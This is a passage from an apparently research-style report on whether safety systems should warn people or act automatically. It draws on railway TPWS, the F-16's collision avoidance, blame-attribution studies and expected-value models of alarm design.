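RAIB found that the high-speed train's brakes met the railway's standards but were weaker than the designers of TPWS had assumed for that signal. After an earlier incident there, an investigation panel had recommended a stronger version of TPWS, but Network Rail, which owns the track, had not yet installed it. So the automatic system also depended on people, including those who set its assumptions and those who decided where to spend money on it. TPWS still cut the train's speed at the point of danger by about two thirds, after the driver had cancelled two warnings and kept the power on.

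TPWS has other limits. The railway has not fitted it at every signal, staff can switch it off, and a driver can reset it after it has stopped the train and continue. The original display does not show whether the train braked for a red signal, excessive speed or an AWS warning, so a driver may think the equipment is faulty. Engineers had to add a warning to make the automatic brakes safer. A newer panel announces by voice that the train has passed a red signal or was going too fast, and instructs the driver to contact the signaller.

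A more complete system would supervise the train's speed all the time. Britain considered installing one nationwide after crashes in the late 1980s but rejected it as too expensive, according to *Signalling system evolution and historical context*. A later public inquiry accepted TPWS as a much cheaper stopgap for no more than ten years, but it is still in use. TPWS has worked so well, according to Rail Engineer, that it is hard to justify its replacement, the European Train Control System (ETCS), on safety grounds alone. ETCS also needs correct data on each train's weight, length and brakes. If someone enters too high a figure for the brakes, it cannot reliably stop the train in time.

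### What the two histories leave open

Engineers built Auto GCAS and TPWS because warnings had failed, and few organisations replace warnings that work, so these cases cannot show how often warnings fail in general. Airliners, like the F-16, were at risk of flying into the ground, but according to Billings these crashes fell sharply once airline crews had a terrain warning. Warnings probably worked better in airliners because airline pilots have no reason to dive at the ground and rarely lose consciousness. Airliners also have a second pilot who can respond if the first does not, so a warning that works there may not help a fighter pilot in an 8 g turn.

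Both changes kept a warning alongside the automated action. Auto GCAS displays converging arrows and sounds an alert before it takes over, and trains with TPWS still have the AWS horn. The evidence therefore supports adding an automatic response to a warning, but does not show how well the response would work alone.

The F-16 system also takes very little authority from the pilot. Its designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the mission, and to prevent collisions. The pilot decides how low to fly and how steeply to dive, and can override the system or turn it off. The system acts only after the pilot's last chance to recover has passed. Even Billings accepted automation for tasks too urgent for people, so he would have had little reason to object. Supporters of automated action can fairly reply that this exception concedes their main point, because a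 pilot who cannot react within the last half-second cannot use any authority over it.

Acting so late is possible only because an F-16 can pull up very quickly and the terrain is fixed and mapped. Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent. AFRL's system for avoiding them has to choose among nine manoeuvres while the aircraft exchange position data, and ahead of flight tests planned for 2022, the laboratory still had no data link suitable for use in service. The engineers also had to make sure that pulling up to avoid the ground would not cause a collision with another aircraft.

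An automatic system cannot wait until the last half-second to brake a train. At Didcot the brakes came on 476 metres before the point of danger, which was still too late to stop the train before it. To be sure of stopping a heavy train in time, the system has to act while the driver could still brake, so it will sometimes overrule a driver who was about to brake.

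## The objection that warnings move blame to the user

Some critics object that a warning may do little to help a user prevent an accident and still make the accident look like the user's fault. For example, when a train passes a red signal after its driver has cancelled the warning horn, the driver seems to be at fault.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this objection its best-known form. Elish, an anthropologist, takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She uses it for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

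### From shared control to blame

She argues that as engineers automate a system, what happens depends more on its software, its designers and the managers who maintain it, and less on the operator, but the operator is still held responsible. Autopilots do most of the flying on a modern airliner, yet American rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, as they have for decades. When something goes wrong, people therefore focus on the operator, and a verdict of human error leaves the design looking sound, even if nobody intended to shift the blame.

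One of her main cases is Air France flight 447, the Airbus whose airspeed probes iced up over the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed readings, so it disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode in which they no longer overrode commands that would stall the aircraft, so the pilots had to take control just as this protection was removed.

One of the junior pilots pulled the stick back, and a synthetic voice soon called out "STALL". The remedy for a stall is to lower the nose, but he kept raising it. At one point one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel the other's stick move. The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, but the angle reached 41. The computer treated such extreme readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, even though the stall had worsened. Whenever a pilot began to correct the stall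 by lowering the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the probes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators described a combination of causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems, the crew's training and their responses, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish points to a CNN story that did not mention until its second half that Airbus already knew about icing in these probes and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Certification rules add to the problem because they treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

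The case supports Elish's claim about blame better than her claim about control. More than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet and the crew could have recovered with a standard manoeuvre. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react, but argues that years of monitoring automation had left them badly prepared to use it. That is a failure of design and training, but the pilots still had some control.

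She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The operators had no way to see the fault, and months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer when the story became public. So operators do not always take the blame, and they may be most exposed to it in the first days after a dramatic accident.

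### Four kinds of responsibility

Part of the dispute comes from using "responsibility" in several senses. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish four. Role responsibility means the duties that go with a job, such as a captain's duty to fly the aircraft safely. Causal responsibility is how far a person's actions contributed to the outcome. Legal responsibility is liability to punishment or to paying compensation, and moral responsibility concerns whether the person deserves praise or blame.

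A warning leaves role responsibility with the user. Elish objects that the user may have little causal responsibility but still receive the legal and moral blame, because blame follows the role. Testing this objection requires a way to estimate how much of the outcome the user caused.

Douer and Meyer's estimate uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. Let Y be what the system signals and X what the person does. The person's share is then

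Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X).

H(X) is the uncertainty about the person's action before anyone knows the system's signal, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about signal and action together. The share is zero if the signal determines what the person does and 100% if the person ignores it.

Suppose a machine flags half the items on a production line as faulty. An inspector has full authority to reject or pass each item, but does what the machine indicates 99% of the time, and the exceptions are equally common among flagged and unflagged items. The inspector rejects half the items overall, so H(X) is one bit. The uncertainty left once the signal is known is

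H(X | Y) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

The inspector's share is about 8%, even though the inspector has the last word on every item. The share rises quickly with independence, and would be 47% for an inspector who departed from the machine 10% of the time.

The score does not measure how good the person's contribution is. If the machine is wrong on 1% of items and the inspector corrects exactly those, the score is 8% and there are no errors left. An inspector who overrides the machine at random on 1% of items also scores 8%, but nearly doubles the error rate. The score is also an average over many decisions, whereas blame usually concerns one. The first inspector's share is small on average, but that inspector determines the outcome on every item the machine gets wrong.

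Douer and Meyer modeled a rational user who knows how accurate the machine is. In their model, the human share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets. The share is the same whether the machine waits for approval or acts unless someone stops it. It rises if the person and the machine's designers disagree about which errors are worse, because the person then has reason to follow the machine less. The model ignores time pressure, which would often reduce a real user's share further.

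### A false alert in a dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. When a milk tank is empty, a sensor alerts the control room and the operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports that a full tank is empty. Even so, 99.975% of alerts are correct.

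Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average. Climbing up to check a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750, mostly in lost production. Suppose an operator who is right about a tank's state 90% of the time doubts an alert. The alert is so reliable that, even then, the tank is 99.8% likely to be empty. The expected loss from flushing it is about 11 shekels, far less than the cost of checking. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, which makes the operator's causal share zero.

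The researchers then asked five employees about a worker who obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the worker had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the worker fully responsible, and the finance manager, the quality manager and a production worker gave answers similar to the supervisor's.

Five people are too few to show how managers in general think. The calculation also leaves out the supervisor's point that the operator could have called a colleague who had filled the tank half an hour earlier. A call is easier than a climb, but the factory gets about 144 of these alerts a day, and an operator who called about every doubtful one would make about 14 calls a day to catch a fault that occurs once a month.

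### Who gets the blame in experiments

Experiments give broader evidence, mostly by asking people to read about an accident and rate those involved. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described cars that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. If only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one. If both did, participants blamed the machine less than the human. In one of the paper's studies, the average rating for the machine and its maker was 75.6 when the car drove itself with no human involved, 59.5 when a human was supervising the machine, and 48.5 when the human was driving and the machine should have stepped in.

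That result fits Elish's argument, since the mere presence of a human who could have acted took blame off the machine. The effect disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Meier, Wylie and Laham did not find the effect at all. *Who's to Blame?* reports their three studies of driving, medical and military decisions, with 628 participants, in which blame depended on which party had broken a norm and not on whether that party was human.

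A closer test of the objection is whether people blame the user less when the user could hardly have acted. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues told 250 participants about a car that had driven itself for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle. It warned the driver to take over at once, which left almost no time to act. The driver failed to take over and the car crashed. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points above the car's and 56 above the manufacturer's. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to take over, but did not shift any blame to the manufacturer for that reason. It made no difference whether the driver had been reading the news on the car's screen or daydreaming.

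However, warnings do not always increase a user's blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 388 people about a crash in a car with an AI assistant that advised the driver by voice or by vibrating the wheel. Participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible, on a 200-point scale, when the assistant was active than when it was inactive. When 194 other people judged a version with an ordinary warning device, the driver's rating fell by 17 points, which was not distinguishable from no change in the main analysis. The two estimates overlap, so it is unclear whether the AI label mattered. In both versions, participants still gave the driver most of the blame.

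Medical studies suggest the opposite. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes research in which more than 1,300 mock jurors judged radiologists who missed an abnormality more harshly if an AI had detected it than if there had been no AI. A correct warning is damaging evidence against the user who dismissed it, regardless of how accurate the system's other warnings were.

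Organisations share the blame too, and how much they get depends on the user's position. The hospital experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describe a case in which an AI system classes a patient as low priority and the patient then dies. In the first experiment, 260 participants read that a nurse had to approve each classification, could step in when necessary, or had no part in the decision. They blamed the nurse about equally in the first two versions and much less in the third, a very large difference of more than 1.39 standard deviations. When the nurse had no part, ratings of the IT staff who designed the system and the board that commissioned it also changed, by more than 0.73 standard deviations, while the AI's rating stayed the same. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports a similar pattern, in which people held supervisors more responsible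 when the AI was supervised, and everyone else connected with it more responsible when it was autonomous.

The second hospital experiment, with 520 participants, also varied the quality of the design. In the better version, the system responded to the considerations that the people in charge cared about, and at least one person understood what it could and could not do. When the system did not meet these conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they blamed the nurse just as much as before. Design quality accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings of the staff and board.

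### What users feel responsible for

Users' own sense of responsibility follows their real choices more closely. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action. A simulated AI let one group choose from all six actions and limited the other groups to four, two or one. It never blocked the right action, but in the last round there was no right action, because every one led to a crash so that everyone would experience a failure.

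Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did. The number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in the ranked answers about responsibility, a large effect. Participants with one option also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. People with two options felt as responsible as people with six. Those with one option could refuse it, but they did so in only about 3% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

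Safety followed the same pattern. Participants with one option, which left them no real choice, made the correct decision more often than the others, but cutting six options to four or two brought no detectable improvement. Participants who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible. The drone was imaginary, and the participants were not trained operators, who might feel a stronger duty whatever options they had.

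People who do have a choice often rely too much on their own judgment. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer asked 60 students to spot defective items with help from a red or green signal. When the students were poor at the task and the signal was good, their ideal share of the decision was 12%, but they took 46%. With the signal's help, their sensitivity (d′) was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the signal alone, so they would have done better by always following it.

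People watching someone use a machine see less of its influence than the user does. For *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2020), Douer and Meyer ran the same task with 30 pairs of students, one working and one watching. On a seven-point scale, the students doing the work rated their own responsibility at 4.5 with a poor signal and 2.5 with a good one. The observers' ratings of the workers' responsibility fell only from 4.2 to 3.1. The difference is modest, but it is consistent with the answers in the dairy, where only the control-room operator thought the worker bore little responsibility.

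Feeling responsible may not be enough to make people act. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study of self-driving cars. Drivers said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency did not predict whether they intended to take back control in an emergency.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of warnings can answer that many users have the time, knowledge and control to respond. Someone who sees a browser warning can think about it for as long as they like, and knows whether they meant to visit the site. A train driver who passes a yellow signal normally has enough distance to stop at the red one. Blaming these users for ignoring a warning may be harsh, but they are not moral crumple zones. The objection does apply to a driver who has one second to take over from an automated system, so each warning has to be judged on whether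 its user could have noticed it, understood it and acted in time.

Another reply is that taking authority away from users may leave nobody answerable. Some philosophers think that machines that learn can behave in ways no human could have predicted, so no human deserves the blame. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes John Danaher's argument that robots cannot be blamed either, because they lack the necessary mental capacities. Sven Nyholm answers that people set a machine's goals and supervise it, and so remain responsible for what it does. Others add that the ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover most cases.

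The worry is weaker for conventional machines. After the near miss at Didcot, for example, investigators could trace the late braking to people's earlier assumptions and decisions. Keeping a person in charge solves the problem only if that person can affect the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn against "pseudo-choices", which let an operator press something without giving them a useful decision to make.

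The most important reply is that unfair blame does not make a design less safe. In the earlier invented example, a warning cut crashes from 50 to 20. If everyone unfairly blames the driver for all 20, there are still 30 fewer crashes. Elish says she is not arguing against automation, which has made flying much safer. Her objection is about justice, and it matters for safety only if blame changes what makers or users do.

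### When shifted blame raises the danger

Shifting blame to users can change what a manufacturer does if it also shifts the cost of accidents. Suppose a better sensor would cost a manufacturer $2 million and prevent accidents costing $5 million. A manufacturer that has to pay for the accidents will fit the sensor. If users bear 70% of the cost, the manufacturer would save only $1.5 million and has no financial reason to fit it. The users would save $3.5 million, but they cannot redesign the product. Making users pay can still reduce accidents if they can easily prevent them by being attentive, but it achieves little where users play almost no part in causing them.

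Awad and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that lawsuits may put too little pressure on manufacturers if juries blame machines less whenever a human shares control. They suggest that national safety rules may have to provide that pressure instead.

Blame may also affect the choice between a warning and automated action. People put all the blame on a car that swerves or brakes wrongly, because only the car has made a mistake, but they split the blame between the car and the driver if the car fails to act. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) suggests that manufacturers may therefore make safety systems more passive. A company that wanted only to avoid blame would choose a warning even where automatic braking would prevent more crashes.

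None of these studies observed a manufacturer making such a decision, and there is evidence that other pressures can outweigh this one. Honda fitted automatic brakes to millions of cars despite the risk of being blamed for false braking. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off emergency cooling pumps because of misleading instrument readings. The presidential commission also stressed human failures, but one of its central recommendations was more attention to how people and control systems work together, and the industry still came under pressure to improve its designs.

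The evidence on defensive behaviour is more direct, though it too concerns incentives. In a 2026 mock-jury study, an AI flagged the brain scan of a patient with a suspected stroke as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. The patient's injury was the same in both cases. In practice, a second look might catch some bleeds, but it would leave less time for other patients.

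Agreeing with the AI can also protect a radiologist from blame. The same team found earlier that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for an interpretation that matched the AI's, according to Penn State. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to accept a flag that looks wrong, and the patient may then undergo tests or treatment for a condition they don't have. If many radiologists did this, hospitals would lose the independent judgement that was the reason for leaving the decision with a doctor. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong is a partial remedy, since the team found that jurors who learned this were less inclined to blame the radiologist.

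## The case for choosing by accuracy, time and cost

Some researchers think the right design depends on how accurate the person and the machine are, how much time there is to respond, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. They don't think every system can follow Billings, who wanted the pilot to make the final decision, or the standard for machinery, which ranks a warning sign below a guard or an automatic stop.

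In 1951 Paul Fitts edited a list that described people as better at judgement and improvisation and machines as better at speed and repetition, so that a designer could give each task to whichever did it better. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba, repeats the criticism in *Adaptive Automation* (2003) that the list is too general and has no numbers. People also get tired or run short of time, so a person who outperforms the machine now may not do so an hour later. Inagaki concludes that qualitative argument cannot settle whether the person or the machine should have authority, and that designers need mathematical models, simulations and experiments.

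### The expected-value rule

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed using expected value to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. To calculate it, the designer needs to know how often failures occur (the base rate), how often the person and the machine each miss a failure or give a false alarm, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions.

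In a simple version, correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the base rate, m the share of dangers that the machine misses, and f the share of safe cases in which it gives a false alarm. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of acting needlessly. The machine's expected cost per case is then

pmM + (1 − p)fF.

The person's expected cost has the same form, with a miss rate m′ and a false alarm rate f′. The machine is the better choice when

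p(m′ − m)M > (1 − p)(f − f′)F.

If the machine misses fewer events but gives more false alarms, the left side is the loss avoided through fewer misses and the right side is the loss added by the extra false alarms.

Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous. A person misses 20% of the dangers and acts needlessly in 0.1% of safe cases, while a machine misses 1% of the dangers and acts needlessly in 1% of safe cases. Over 100,000 cases, the machine misses 19 fewer dangers but acts needlessly about 900 more times. It is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 47 times as bad as a needless action. If one case in 100 were dangerous, the machine would be better once a miss was about five times as bad. So it may be right to let the same machine decide in one place and not in another, even if its error rates and the person's are the same in both.

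### Why most warnings of rare dangers are false

The machine in this example catches 99% of dangers and gives a false alarm in only 1% of safe cases, which sounds excellent. With one danger per 1,000 cases, 100,000 cases include 100 dangers, and the machine detects 99 of them. It also gives 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 cases. Its positive predictive value is therefore

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09,

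so about 9% of its warnings are right. If the danger occurred in one case in 10,000, only about 1% would be.

Catching every danger would raise the share of warnings that are correct only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this reasoning to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false alarm rate will mostly warn drivers who are not about to crash.

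A low positive predictive value does not prove that the designer chose the wrong setting. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for the best threshold. If correct decisions again cost nothing, a detector should respond when its reading is at least

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (F / M)

times as likely in a dangerous case as in a safe one. With one danger per 1,000 cases and a miss that costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, β is about 10. If a miss costs 10,000 times as much, β is about 0.1, and the detector should respond even to readings that are more typical of safe cases. Most of its alarms will then be false, and the setting will still be right.

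### One detector that can warn or act

Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion compares a person with a machine. A designer who already has a detector faces the slightly different choice of whether to connect it to a warning or to the brakes. The comparison below is this report's own illustration, based on the expected-value approach and using invented numbers.

Let V be the detector's positive predictive value. Let c₁ be the chance that the user acts on a true warning, and c₀ the chance that the user acts on a false one. Automated action handles every real danger but also acts on every false alarm, so its expected cost per detection is

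(1 − V)F.

With a warning, there is a loss if the user ignores a real danger or acts on a false alarm. The expected cost is

V(1 − c₁)M + (1 − V)c₀F.

The warning is better when its cost is lower, which is when

(1 − V)(1 − c₀)F > V(1 − c₁)M.

The left side is the harm that users avoid by ignoring false warnings, and the right side is the harm they allow by ignoring true ones. The earlier example of false braking is the special case where no driver brakes for a false warning. In that example, automatic braking was the better choice unless about one in 120 false brakings caused a crash.

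The formula assumes that the warning and the automated action would come at the same moment. It also assumes that the right action always averts the danger, whoever takes it, and that users do nothing unless warned. It assigns a needless action the same cost whether a person or the machine takes it, and assigns no cost to the warning itself.

Suppose that 5% of detections are correct, that users act on 60% of true warnings and 30% of false ones, and that a miss costs 100. The right side of the inequality is then 2, and the left side is 0.665F. Automated action has the lower expected cost if a needless action costs 1, and the warning does if it costs 10. The table gives the expected costs per 100 detections, including the cost of having no system.

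| Cost of a needless action | No system | Warning | Automated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 228.5 | 95 |
| 10 | 500 | 485 | 950 |
| 20 | 500 | 770 | 1,900 |

Of the three designs, automated action is best when a needless action costs less than about 3, a warning is best from there up to about 10.5, and having no system is best above that. When a needless action costs 10, the warning costs about half as much as automated action but only 3% less than having no system, so comparing it only with automated action would greatly overstate its benefit.

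The best design also changes with the detector's accuracy. If a needless action costs 10, doing nothing is best when fewer than about 5% of detections are right, a warning is best between there and about 15%, and automated action is best above that. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes a program that chooses in a similar way. It estimates the probability that someone reading an email wants to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate and the costs, it does nothing, asks the user, or opens the calendar without asking.

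### What the user has to contribute

The result depends heavily on whether users can tell true warnings from false ones. Suppose they cannot, so that c₁ and c₀ are equal. The terms for ignoring a warning then cancel, and the warning beats automated action only when

(1 − V)F > VM.

The right side is the benefit of acting on a typical alarm, and the left side is the harm. A warning is therefore better than acting automatically only where acting on every alarm does more harm than good, and in that case switching the system off would be better still. If users respond to a random 60% of warnings, the expected result falls between those of always acting and never acting, so it can't be better than both.

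Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, reached the same conclusion about advice. In their example, a computer is right 70% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. The person accepts the computer's advice in half the cases, without being able to tell good advice from bad. When they reject it, they have less time to solve the problem and are right only 40% of the time. Together, the person and the computer are right 55% of the time, less often than either alone.

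A more discerning person accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad. This raises the score to 66%, better than the person alone but worse than always obeying the computer. To do better than both, the person has to be very discerning. If they accept 90% of the good advice and only 10% of the bad, they reach 68% even with a computer that is right just 55% of the time. The paper suggests teaching users where an aid is likely to fail, or having the aid flag those cases.

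This makes Billings's argument about the pilot's knowledge more precise. A user can tell true warnings from false ones only with information that the detector lacks or has not used. Drivers have such information if they can see that the object ahead is a plastic bag, but not if they can see only the flashing warning light.

Even a user's independent information may add little to an alert's accuracy. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible performance of a person who uses both their own observations and a yes-or-no alert. If the person and the alert each have a d′ of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. If the alert's d′ is 2 and the person's is 1, they can reach at most about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. These limits assume that the person gives the alert exactly the right weight, but in the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people usually gave good alerts too little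 weight and worthless ones too much.

The calculation assumes a yes-or-no decision, so it does not prove that experts are useless alongside a good detector. A pilot who hears an alarm may also use it to work out what else is wrong with the aircraft. Meyer and Kuchar accept that alerts can help in such ways and may save effort even when they do not improve detection.

Real cases also violate the other assumptions. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a terrain warning at once but forgot that they had earlier extended the speed brakes, which slow an aircraft down, and the plane crashed. Inagaki thinks a mechanism that automatically retracted the brakes when the pilots applied full thrust could have prevented the crash. The pilots would still have decided to climb, and the mechanism would only have helped carry out their decision.

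Users also notice many dangers without help. Nadler, Young and Fisher point out in *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses* that warnings often come after a bus driver has seen the pedestrian.

### When there is no time to decide

Inagaki's best-known analysis concerns an engine failure during take-off. Under the standard rule, the pilot should abort if the engine fails below a certain decision speed, and should take off and then make an emergency landing if it fails above that speed. The decision speed varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions.

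The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin to stop. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure but may call for a different decision.

Inagaki's model gives the expected loss after an alert sounds. It accounts for false alerts, for pilots who misunderstand the situation or hesitate, and for the different costs of wrong and late decisions. In a 2000 paper, Inagaki used it to prove that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot. The pilot should have authority while the aircraft is far below the decision speed, and the computer should take over when the aircraft is almost at that speed and the pilot may hesitate. In between, the better choice depends on the situation.

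An aircraft travelling at 140 knots covers about 144 metres in two seconds. A pilot has time to check whether an alert is genuine early in the take-off run, but near the decision speed a two-second delay may leave too little runway to stop.

The wording of the alert also makes the decision harder. A pilot who sees "Engine failure" should stop if the aircraft is below the decision speed and continue if it is above it, so the pilot has to interpret the message before acting. Inagaki proposed that the display also show "Go" or "Abort". But in an experiment with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with the improved display than when authority moved between the person and the computer. Aircraft designers already accept that a warning can be harmful at this stage. After the aircraft passes the decision speed, the fire bell stays silent until, for example, the aircraft has climbed to 400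 feet or 25 seconds have passed.

Users with less time are also worse at telling true warnings from false ones. A driver with five seconds can look at the road and judge whether the warning is right, but a driver with half a second can only obey it or ignore it, so c₁ and c₀ move closer together. If they become equal, a warning cannot be the best design.

### Why a warning has to come earlier

Assuming that a warning and an automated action come at the same moment favors warnings, because an automatic system can often wait longer for better evidence, as the F-16's does.

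Goodrich and Boer estimated that when a car is drifting out of its lane, a warning does most for safety about four seconds before the car crosses the line, and automatic steering about two seconds before. They based the warning time on the 1.5 to 4 seconds that most drivers take to respond to something unexpected. In a simulation, their model driver took 2.2 seconds to register the car's position and 1.2 seconds to steer back to the centre. An automatic controller needs only the steering time, because its sensors monitor the lane continuously. The further ahead the system has to predict, the more often it wrongly predicts a departure.

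Suppose that a warning has to come when only 5% of detections are right, as before, but that an automatic system can wait until 20% are right without missing any dangers. For each real danger, there are 19 false warnings but four needless actions. If a miss costs 100 and a needless action costs 10, the expected cost per real danger is 97 for the warning and 40 for automated action. If the automatic system had to act as early as the warning, its expected cost would rise to 190, and the warning would be the better choice.

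Waiting may make the action less effective, as it did for the train at Didcot. In this example, automated action would still be better than the warning if it averted at least 43% of the dangers.

Designers can also use two stages, with an early caution followed by a more urgent warning or an automated action. In a driving simulator, Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, tested cautions that came before an urgent alert. Drivers who received the cautions avoided hazards more successfully than drivers who had only the urgent alert or no alert, and they responded earlier and more consistently. Early warnings can therefore be worth having even though they are more often unnecessary. The experiment did not compare the cautions with automatic braking.

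### Disputed costs

The most common objection to this approach is that people disagree about how bad each kind of error is. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) illustrates this in criminal courts by comparing judges with an algorithm that assesses the risk posed by defendants. A false positive means treating someone as a risk who was not one, and a false negative means failing to treat someone as a risk who was. The judges' decisions were preferable if a false positive counted at least 1.63 times as much as a false negative when the outcome was a failure to appear in court, and at least 0.35 times as much when it was a new violent crime. Better data could make these thresholds more precise, but could not show how bad it is to detain someone needlessly.

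The designer also has to choose what to measure. Inagaki describes a simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant. A system that acted unless the operator vetoed it finished soonest on average, but a more automated system, which acted first and informed the operator afterwards, placed less mental load on the operator.

A designer who skips the calculation still makes a judgement about costs. Setting a system to act whenever the probability of danger reaches 5%, for example, is right only if a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm. Writing the costs down lets other people challenge them. People don't have to agree on exact figures. In the example with equal timing, those who put the cost of a needless action at 0.5 and those who put it at 2 would both choose automated action.

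Expected value also treats a rare catastrophe and many small losses as equal if they add up to the same amount. A designer who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome may reasonably want another criterion, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss some alternatives.

### Rates that change with use

The error rates and response rates may change once people start using the system, which is a harder problem. Nadler and colleagues compare three invented settings for a pedestrian warning on a bus that meets ten real threats per 100 miles. They assume that the chance of hitting a pedestrian is 0.1% after a correct warning, 10% after a miss and 1% after a false alarm, and that each collision costs $2 million.

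| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Expected cost per 100 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive | 2 | 2 | $456,000 |
| Middle | 1 | 3 | $278,000 |
| Most sensitive | 0.1 | 20 | $439,800 |

The middle setting looks clearly best if the chance of a collision after each kind of event is the same at every setting. Nadler and colleagues expect that chance to change with the mix of warnings. Drivers who trust a system that rarely gives false alarms may look out less carefully, and so be more likely to hit someone when it misses a pedestrian. If the chance of a collision after a missed pedestrian doubled to 20% at the middle setting and nothing else changed, that setting's expected cost would rise to $478,000, making it the worst of the three.

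Small changes can reverse the comparison between warning and acting just as easily. When a needless action costs 10, the warning is better than no system only if users act on at least 57% of true warnings, assuming they still act on 30% of false ones. A fall of a few percentage points from the original 60% would make it worse than no system. If the response rates for true and false warnings fell in the same proportion, the warning would do less good but still be better than no system. Designers therefore need response rates from people who have used a system for some time, and have to measure them again after changing its threshold.

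### Consent

Expected value also leaves out whether the user has agreed to the action. In simulator experiments described by Inagaki and Sheridan, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that stopped them from changing lanes into the path of a faster car. This system prevented more accidents than a warning did and, by design, never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. One compromise is to stiffen the steering wheel, so that the driver can still change lanes by turning the wheel harder.

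A designer can count loss of freedom as a cost, as Goodrich and Boer do. But a large enough gain in safety will outweigh any cost, and some people think no gain can justify acting without permission. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of AI agents that offer help without being asked. In their framework, the agent first rules out every action it has no permission to take, then compares the expected values of the rest. It cannot infer permission from the user's behaviour, such as having accepted similar help before.

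This is a sensible rule for an assistant that manages someone's calendar, but it is harder to apply to a car, whose driver also puts other people at risk.

### Where the positions part

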